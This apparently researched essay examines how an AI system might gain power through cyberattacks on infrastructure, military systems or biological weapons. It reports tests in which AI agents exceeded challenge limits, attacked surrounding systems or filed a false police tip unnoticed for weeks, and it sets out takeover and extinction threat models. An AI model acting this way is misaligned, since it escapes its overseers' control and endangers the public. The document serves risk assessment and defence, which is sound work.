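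Smaller violations are common. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models sometimes went outside the limits of AISI's hacking challenges to reach their goal. The rate ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs of each model.

But more capable models do not always behave worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company built simulated tests that gave models the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests when run without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, though far better at hacking, never did. This is encouraging, although a model might refrain from attacking because it recognises the test.

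People were sometimes slow to notice what the agents were doing. At AISI, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the security team did not discover it until 28 July, when they contained it within about an hour. The team noticed it through general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. In another July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Mythos 5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" ("Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...", The Business Times, October 2026). These agents were not trying hard to stay hidden for months, and the companies' reports would not include any agent that did so successfully.

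## From breaking into networks to controlling critical systems

Breaking into a power company's office network usually isn't enough to cut off anyone's electricity. To control people through their power supply, an AI system would have to reach the computers that run the equipment, learn how to disrupt it, and keep control while engineers tried to take it back. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* lists hacking first among the ways an AI system might gain power. It argues that a very capable system could probably break into almost anything, and that compromising a crucial service would give it real power over humans. How much power would depend on how long the system could keep control, and so far nobody who has attacked a power grid or pipeline has kept control for long.

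### Getting in, causing damage and keeping control

An attacker needs one working weakness to get in. Britain's NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Attackers exploited a flaw in a public-facing program, tricked somebody with a message, misused a real account or came in through a remote access service. Defenders can connect fewer systems to the internet, install updates quickly and ask users for more than a password.

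Disrupting a physical service takes more knowledge than breaking into a network. The attacker has to get from the office computers to the industrial control system and understand how that particular plant works. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, treats this as a separate stage. It counts a break-in as an attack on an industrial system only if it affects operations. Defenders can separate the control network from the office network, let data leave the control network but not enter it, and watch for unusual commands.

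An attacker who wants lasting control must also keep it after being discovered. Engineers can disconnect the network, restore it from backups, replace damaged equipment or run the plant by hand. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that operators rehearse running or safely shutting down their equipment, assuming that the control system is working against them. Keeping a service running for the attacker's own benefit is even harder than breaking it, because the attacker still needs the staff to come to work.

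A hacker who steals money, however, can keep it after the victim locks them out. The largest cryptocurrency theft as of March 2022 took $624 million from the Ronin Network, and according to 80,000 Hours nobody noticed for six days. Hacking may therefore be more useful to an AI system for stealing money and secrets than for keeping control of a power grid.

### What past attacks achieved

The attacks in this table are among the best-documented cases of hackers disrupting important services.

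| Attack | What it disrupted | Known cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | — | Up to 6 hours; companies still working under constraints two months later |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption | — | Just over an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Computers at large companies worldwide | About $10 billion | 10 days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its systems |
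| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast | $4.4 million ransom, plus the cost of the shutdown | Nearly a week |

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. SANS and E-ISAC think the attackers could have been inside the networks for six months or more beforehand. They tried to slow the repairs by wiping computers, disabling equipment at substations and interfering with backup power. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage.

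The companies still restored the power, because people could operate the switches manually without the computers. SecurityWeek reports that the longest outages lasted six hours. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected only a small share of the country's consumers, though they expect the companies themselves saw it as critical. All three companies were still running with restrictions when CISA published its account in February 2016, so the damage to the control systems lasted longer than the power outages.

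A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv and the surrounding area for just over an hour. CCDCOE's *Industroyer* describes how they used software that could run without its operators and was set to act at a chosen time. Dragos's *CRASHOVERRIDE* concludes that the blackout was only the first part of a more ambitious attack, and Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security company, believes the attackers hoped to cause wider outages and physical destruction. If he is right, even a well-prepared group that had already turned off the power failed to control the equipment well enough to do the further damage it planned.

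NotPetya, a destructive program, did far more economic damage. It spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world, and the American and British governments blamed Russia for it, as Fortune (2018) reported. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. A list on the magazine site Zinio includes losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck and $400 million at FedEx. Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman said this would normally take at least six months, but the staff did it in ten days, according to CIO Dive. Maersk worked almost without computers during that time, yet the volume it shipped fell by only 20 per cent.

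Colonial Pipeline shut down its own fuel pipeline after criminals broke into the company's computers, to keep the attack from spreading to the systems that operate the pipeline (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The network was down for nearly a week, according to S&P Global's *DOJ recovers majority of Bitcoin ransom from Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021). Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million (House Oversight Committee, 2021), and investigators later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins it had paid (MeriTalk). An attacker can therefore stop a critical service without controlling it, if the owners can no longer trust their own computers.

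None of these attackers gained lasting control, but it isn't clear that any of them wanted it. A state trying to hurt an enemy may be satisfied with a blackout, and a criminal gang wants to be paid. These attacks are good evidence that services can recover from sudden disruption, but weaker evidence about an attacker trying to keep control.

Some attackers have stayed inside systems for long periods without disrupting anything. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, is so deep in American critical systems that the security expert Matthew Hartman no longer expects defenders to remove it in the near term. He told The Record that they should still try, but should also divide up their networks and plan to keep services running with intruders inside. The owners still run these systems, so secret access is not control, but it would save an attacker months of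 preparation, and the attacker might be able to use it in many places on the same day.

### If many systems failed at once

In each of these cases, the rest of the world was still working. Maersk could buy computers and fly in staff, and Ukrainian engineers could drive to the substations and phone one another. An attack on electricity, communications, fuel and banking together would make each harder to repair, because repairing one depends partly on the others.

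A simple model shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose an attacker disables a sites a day, and R repair teams each need d days to fix a site. The number of sites waiting for repair then changes each day by

a − R ÷ d

If 100 repair teams each need two days per site, they can fix 50 sites a day. They can keep up with an attacker that disables 40 a day, although about 80 sites will be out of service at any time. If the attacker can make each repair take three days, the same teams fix only 33 a day and the backlog grows without limit. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 tried to slow repairs, but they had prepared their moves in advance. AI agents could in principle watch each repair and adapt their response to it, at hundreds of sites at once.

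The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a repaired site is as easy to attack as before. Engineers who know they are under attack can leave the site disconnected and run it by hand, so a remote attacker would find fewer targets each day. Running a site by hand needs more staff and delivers a worse service, and some modern equipment has no manual controls.

Preparing at many sites also makes the attacker more likely to be noticed. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each intrusion, and the chances are independent, an attacker in 300 networks has about a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed in all of them (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But noticing one intrusion does not reveal the other 299, and Volt Typhoon shows that a campaign can continue after it is exposed.

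Even after a successful attack of this kind, the AI system would not yet govern the society it had badly damaged, and it would also have damaged the power supply for its own chips. To gain control, it would have to make demands and convince people that the attacks would stop if they obeyed. Colonial's payment shows that such pressure can work on a company for a few days, but a government would have much stronger reasons to refuse an enemy that wanted permanent power.

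### Nuclear weapons and other military systems

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. For the "never" part, nuclear states rely on human checks and keep the most sensitive parts of their command systems off public networks. Some of those parts are very old. One US system for sending messages to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

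In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Officers then check that the order is genuine, and the crews of land-based missiles work in pairs so that nobody can launch one alone. An AI system that got into one of the computers involved would still need several people to act.

Keeping a system off the internet doesn't fully protect it. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2010 the Stuxnet virus destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility that had no internet connection. But breaking a machine is easier than making a chain of people and machines carry out a launch. Experts worry at least as much about what those people believe. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the think tank Chatham House, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis argue that engineers designed many of these systems before anyone gave much thought to hacking. They see weaknesses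 in communications and the supply of components, and warn that false data could mislead decision-makers.

Something similar happened by accident in November 1979, when American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers were able to prevent a mistake because they could also check the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. A person who sees only what one compromised system displays offers much less protection, even if the rules give that person the final decision.

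An AI system that tricked a government into a nuclear war would cause destruction, but it would not control anyone's arsenal. Conventional forces may be a more useful target for a takeover. They depend on connected systems for supplies, communications and intelligence, and they increasingly use drones and AI. 80,000 Hours lists gaining control of autonomous weapons as a possible route to destructive power. As with a power grid, disabling such a force would be easier than commanding it, because captured drones would soon need fuel, ammunition and repairs.

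Governments could also give AI this access themselves. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary repeated the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Donald Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

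Voice of America, in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026), noted that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't defined a "major" operation. An officer who approves every recommendation an AI system makes is "involved", but would do little to stop the system from misusing its position. The agreement would help most if it kept both armed forces from connecting AI directly to weapons.

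### Attackers who already use AI

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write tools aimed at Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and run pumps in places such as water plants and power stations. The agencies called this "an active threat", according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026). *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), from the water industry's security network, WaterISAC, describes attackers scouting and developing tools, but not causing an outage.

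Attacks on ordinary networks have grown quickly since then. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers had combined security-testing software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). They broke into some systems and made some services unavailable. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, AI tools could now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

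On 5 December the FBI warned of similar campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. It had observed them since at least October, and they needed little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. US officials increasingly suspect hackers connected with China, which denies it. None of these serious breaches involved control over physical equipment.

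People are directing these campaigns, so the campaigns provide little evidence of what AI systems would do by themselves. But they show how easily existing tools find targets outside a laboratory. A skilled attacker no longer needs to spend days on each target, so organisations that nobody previously thought worth the effort are now worth attacking.

Downloadable models, which the NCSC estimates are only four to six months behind the best ones, make this harder to stop. AISI compared two of them with commercial models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The better one, GLM-5.2, matched commercial models that were four months old on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months old on simulated networks. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the commercial models. Once a developer has released such a model, nobody can withdraw it or monitor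 all its users. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that commercial ones made in April 2026.

This delay affects the risk of a takeover in two opposite ways. Weak and careless attacks by people give defenders a reason to improve their networks before they face anything more capable. But defenders have only a few months to use the best models before attackers have something comparable, and the delay would not apply to a misaligned system inside a leading AI company.

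### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can use the same abilities to look for flaws in their own software. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says AI has helped the British government find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use such tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. A supplier that removes a flaw before release removes it for every customer, whereas an attacker has to exploit a flaw against each victim separately.

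However, somebody still has to fix what the AI finds. When the UK government tested AI models on its own public code, people had to sort and review the findings and prepare the updates. Every user then has to install the update. In November 2026, AI helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites rely on, and governments and companies had to rush out updates (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

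The NCSC advises fixing flaws "within hours, not days". If attackers need a week to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack, an organisation that takes three days to install the update is safe. If AI cuts that week to an hour, an organisation that still takes three days is exposed for 71 hours.

Formal verification could keep some flaws out of software entirely. Ordinary testing tries a program on many inputs, while formal verification uses a computer-checkable mathematical proof to show that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This used to be too slow for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic describes how it and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security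 properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because code that lacks a property can't be proved to have it.

Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker defeat these proofs, because a true theorem has no counterexample to find. But each proof covers only the property it states. One of the Anthropic proofs establishes that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. Most incidents at large organisations begin in one of four ways, and better code mainly addresses one of them, flaws in programs. A proof doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password or correct a misconfigured router like the one in the Zero Energy test.

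### Why defenders may be slower

A defender who makes a mistake can break the service they are protecting, which an attacker usually doesn't care about. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence might therefore struggle to keep up with automated attack. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he argues that the obstacle is mostly organisational, because a company has to be sure that an AI system won't block its customers or shut down a working machine. He suggests starting with low-risk tasks such as advising staff, and calls for research into how to prove that an automated action is safe.

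Old equipment is a harder problem. Many control systems in the energy industry were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet. Some can't run modern protections, and a plant may have to stop production to update others. No AI model can install a fix that the manufacturer never made, so the owner has to replace or disconnect the machine. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advises owners to replace or take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, update or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken into it.

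Attackers are already interested in such systems. Horne said the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind about three quarters (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). The NCSC expects attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure by 2028. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 failed, but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Britain and EU countries blamed Russia's security service for the attack.

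Attackers will probably have the advantage for the next few years, because they can use a new model at once while owners need years to replace pumps, controllers and substations. After that, the advantage could shift to defenders if suppliers verify the most important code and owners disconnect what they cannot update. Owners could get most of that benefit today by keeping manual controls and the staff who know how to use them. But these cost money every year and seem useless until the computers fail, so companies that automate are likely to cut them.

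## Whether AI could develop new weapons, and whether weapons could defeat everyone

Engineers can restart a power station after a cyberattack, but an AI system with weapons of its own could threaten to kill people, and that harm would be permanent. Most research on whether AI could develop such weapons concerns biology, because a disease spreads by itself. A small group with a dangerous pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) could in principle harm people it could not reach with guns or bombs.

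### From knowledge to delivery

Work on a biological weapon has five stages: learning the science, designing the pathogen, making and testing it in a laboratory, producing enough of it, and delivering it. People do much of the learning and design on computers, where AI is strongest. Laboratory work, production and delivery need materials, equipment and skilled people, or robots good enough to replace them. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is only "one small step" on a long pathway.

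Long cyberattacks are hard to finish because many steps must all succeed, and Olvera applies the same reasoning to weapons in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If seven steps each work half the time, the chance that all seven work is less than 1 per cent. If AI raised three of the steps to 90 per cent and did nothing for the other four, the overall chance would rise to about 4.6 per cent, which is nearly six times what it was but still low.

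This calculation allows only one attempt at each step. With five independent attempts, a step that works half the time succeeds at least once in 97 per cent of cases, and all seven steps succeed about 80 per cent of the time. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the people or machines doing the work can recognise a failure and try again. Government weapons programmes could keep trying for years. Olvera thinks the difficulty of the whole chain explains why such programmes have relied on teams with decades of experience and the support of an institution. A person working alone is more likely to run out of money or attract attention.

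Nobody can openly test whether AI helps with every step of making and using a biological weapon. Making parts of one to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so researchers use computer tests and harmless substitutes. As of May 2026, nobody had studied whether AI could help with production on the scale that a weapon needs. The evidence is therefore strongest for learning and design, weaker for laboratory work, and almost absent for production and delivery.

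### What AI knows and what it can design

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, wrote it to measure practical judgement that textbooks don't teach. In 2025, three dozen leading experts answered parts of the test and scored 22 per cent on average. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. Biology novices using AI scored 28 per cent, more than the experts but about half what the models scored alone.

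Novices do better with AI on other computer-based work too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices several sets of biological problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But here as well, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

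Designing a weapon requires more than answering questions. Since 2019, biologists have released over a thousand programs that predict how proteins behave or propose new ones, and using them usually takes expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers tested whether seven AI agents could choose and run such programs. Many of the agents chose a suitable program about 80 per cent of the time when the question named the function it should perform, but they did worse when they had to work that out from a realistic project. Most could run the programs, but not consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help.

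Some of these specialised models can now design a whole virus. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed bacteria, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. These viruses do not infect people, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the result a "powerful warning sign".

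The experiment with AI-designed viruses shows that AI can produce a design that works as a living system, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted a few years ago. However, people still built the viruses and tested which ones worked. They could do this quickly because bacteria grow fast and a dead colony is easy to see. There is no comparably quick test of how a new disease would spread among people. A designer might predict this from knowledge of existing diseases, but the prediction could be badly wrong, and a trial on people would reveal the weapon.

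### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest test of whether AI helps people in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' filters against dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

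The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The virus in the trial was a harmless type that cannot reproduce by itself. The success rates come from the trial's paper and Active Site's summary.

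| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main result: four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. One or two lucky participants could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

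A more precise estimate, which combines all the tasks, is that participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that the models helped somewhat.

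Most experts had expected AI to help more. In a survey before the results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. He also warned that the trial may understate what AI can do in practice, because many people are slow to learn how to use it. Two in five participants never showed the models a picture of their work.

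The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared these predictions with the forecasters' estimates of the danger itself. The median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Those who had predicted the trial well gave much the same estimates as those who had predicted it badly, so the trial's result did little to show whose estimate to trust.

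### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's result has two possible explanations, which have different implications for later models. Perhaps laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which fits this explanation, since a video can show how an expert handles equipment. Or perhaps the models gave bad advice, in which case better models would help more.

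Researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked for an answer in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports their findings for the DNA task. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those 60 as having chosen the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

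The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested several parts, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right parts in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. If we count only these 29, the success rate of the practical work rises from 21 to 41 per cent. Choosing the parts and the method takes no manual skill and is the kind of problem the models should have been able to solve.

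Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect a repeat of the trial to find a larger effect. This seems likely, though 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or talented. The others might have failed in the lab even with perfect advice.

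Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among the scientists involved, they argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience to protect the public. The trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without AI, a task the organisers had expected to be hard. But fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus, which is simpler to make than many natural viruses.

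### Why beginners are a weak guide

These studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Governments and companies worry about uplift because beginners far outnumber experts, and a few beginners may want to do harm. A takeover would depend more on what a capable AI system could do by itself or with helpers it had chosen, which can be very different from the uplift it gives people.

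A beginner can limit what a good model achieves. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored about twice as high as novices using them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists about their Cold War work, points out that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. An AI system acting for itself would not depend on a person to ask the right question or understand the answer.

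It would also not have to rely on beginners. If it had money, it could pay trained biologists, who might not know what their work was for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. Tests with experts have had mixed results. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who used its models, including Mythos, worked faster and wrote better plans for difficult virus experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. But every plan contained a critical error, and the models sometimes encouraged unworkable ideas.

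The trial also made things easier than they would be for an AI system. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and the participants could do the physical work themselves. An AI system would need people to provide all of this, and RAND's proposals for biological security are designed to make that difficult. They include checking who orders genetic material, watching for early signs of misuse and being able to trace an attack to its source. Checks on customers don't depend on how clever the customer is, but someone who controlled a legitimate company could pass them more easily than a stranger could.

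Newer tests measure what AI agents can do without a human partner. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon built *LabBench* (2026) from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genetics. Each agent receives the laboratory's records up to a certain point and must choose the next experiment. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets, based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. These scores are quite uncertain because each agent tried each task only once.

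The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to see that it mattered. That may be easier to correct than ignorance, but it is still a serious weakness for a secret project with nobody to give hints. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) also notes that real laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory results.

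Automated laboratories could remove the need for people to carry out experiments by hand. In March 2026 the company Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service where a scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, an AI agent gives a price, and robots carry it out. The start-up Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots work around the clock while people design the experiments. So far the effect on everyday research seems small. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, only 1 per cent saw AI delivering value in the physical laboratory, compared with 54 per cent for paperwork such as regulatory reports, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

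If that changes, the most important physical limit on an AI system's research will become much weaker, although the owners of automated laboratories could still inspect or refuse orders. As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Active Site scheduled a second trial with newer models for late 2026. It should show whether AI advice has improved enough to help people with laboratory work, but it will again test people using AI rather than AI working alone.

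### Could any weapon kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 2025, asks whether an AI system that had obtained the most destructive weapons people can describe could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician left aside whether AI would want to do this. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

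Vermeer's team first examined nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

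The team took disease more seriously. The number of survivors of a pandemic is roughly

N × (1 − i × f)

where N is the world's population, i is the share of people who catch the disease and f is the share of those who die of it. With 8.2 billion people, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 820,000 alive. Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Those survivors would be thinly spread, though. A city of a million would have about a hundred, so they would have to find one another and feed themselves among the ruins of everything that used to support them.

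The share of people infected matters as much as how deadly the disease is. If 1 per cent of the world's population avoided infection, about 82 million people would live, even if the disease killed everyone who caught it. Vermeer's team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that AI might help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an attacker would have to find and kill them by other means. On this basis, the team counted pandemics as a plausible extinction threat.

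Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. The team did not expect ordinary global warming to do this, because people could move towards the poles.

An AI system would find it very hard to do this in secret. In 2018 scientists discovered from air samples that somebody was making a banned industrial gas, even though the extra emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. A few hundred megatons, even spread over several decades, would be hundreds of times as much each year. But detecting the gas would help only if people could still close the factories, so this is a more realistic danger from an AI system that already had control than from one trying to get it.

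Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to hunt for survivors after society had collapsed.

They say the attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. They judged success would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out, and Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* says the study found that AI is currently unlikely to do this by itself, though it could cause great devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

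Human extinction may not require an AI system to aim at it. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to. Vermeer replies in effect that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right. But an AI system that already controlled the world's industry might change the climate or the use of land for some other reason, regardless of who died. The study does not cover that case, because it looks at attacks on a world that people still run.

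### Losing control long before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce risks of human extinction, argued in a published reply that RAND chose the wrong threshold. People who take power by force seldom kill everybody, it argued, but show enough strength to convince the rest that resistance is hopeless. It added that once an AI system had secure control, it could cause human extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

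The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the population, whereas RAND was asking about weapons that kill more than 99.99 per cent of people.

This is a good reply if the subject is takeover, but the example understates the force that conquest required. The bombs were effective because the German army had already invaded and the Dutch believed that more cities would burn if they fought on. The occupiers then needed soldiers, police and Dutch officials to run the country for five years, while the Dutch government carried on the war from London. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of the force behind the threat. An AI system would need comparable force, either from armed machines or from people willing to obey it.

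The group also objects that by considering only three kinds of attack, RAND was trying to predict what a far more intelligent system would choose. A defender of the study could answer that RAND never claimed to cover everything, and that a list of known dangers is more useful to governments than a warning about unknown ones. Both sides have a point, since we can learn a good deal from the study about extinction by known means but very little about disempowerment. It found that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors, but those survivors might still live under the control of the AI system that fired it.

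Weapons of mass destruction are also much more useful to a would-be ruler for threatening people than for governing them. If an AI system still needed human technicians to maintain its computers, releasing a pandemic would kill people it depended on. A credible threat would do the system less harm, but making one would require it to reveal itself while its opponents could still act.

### Armed machines

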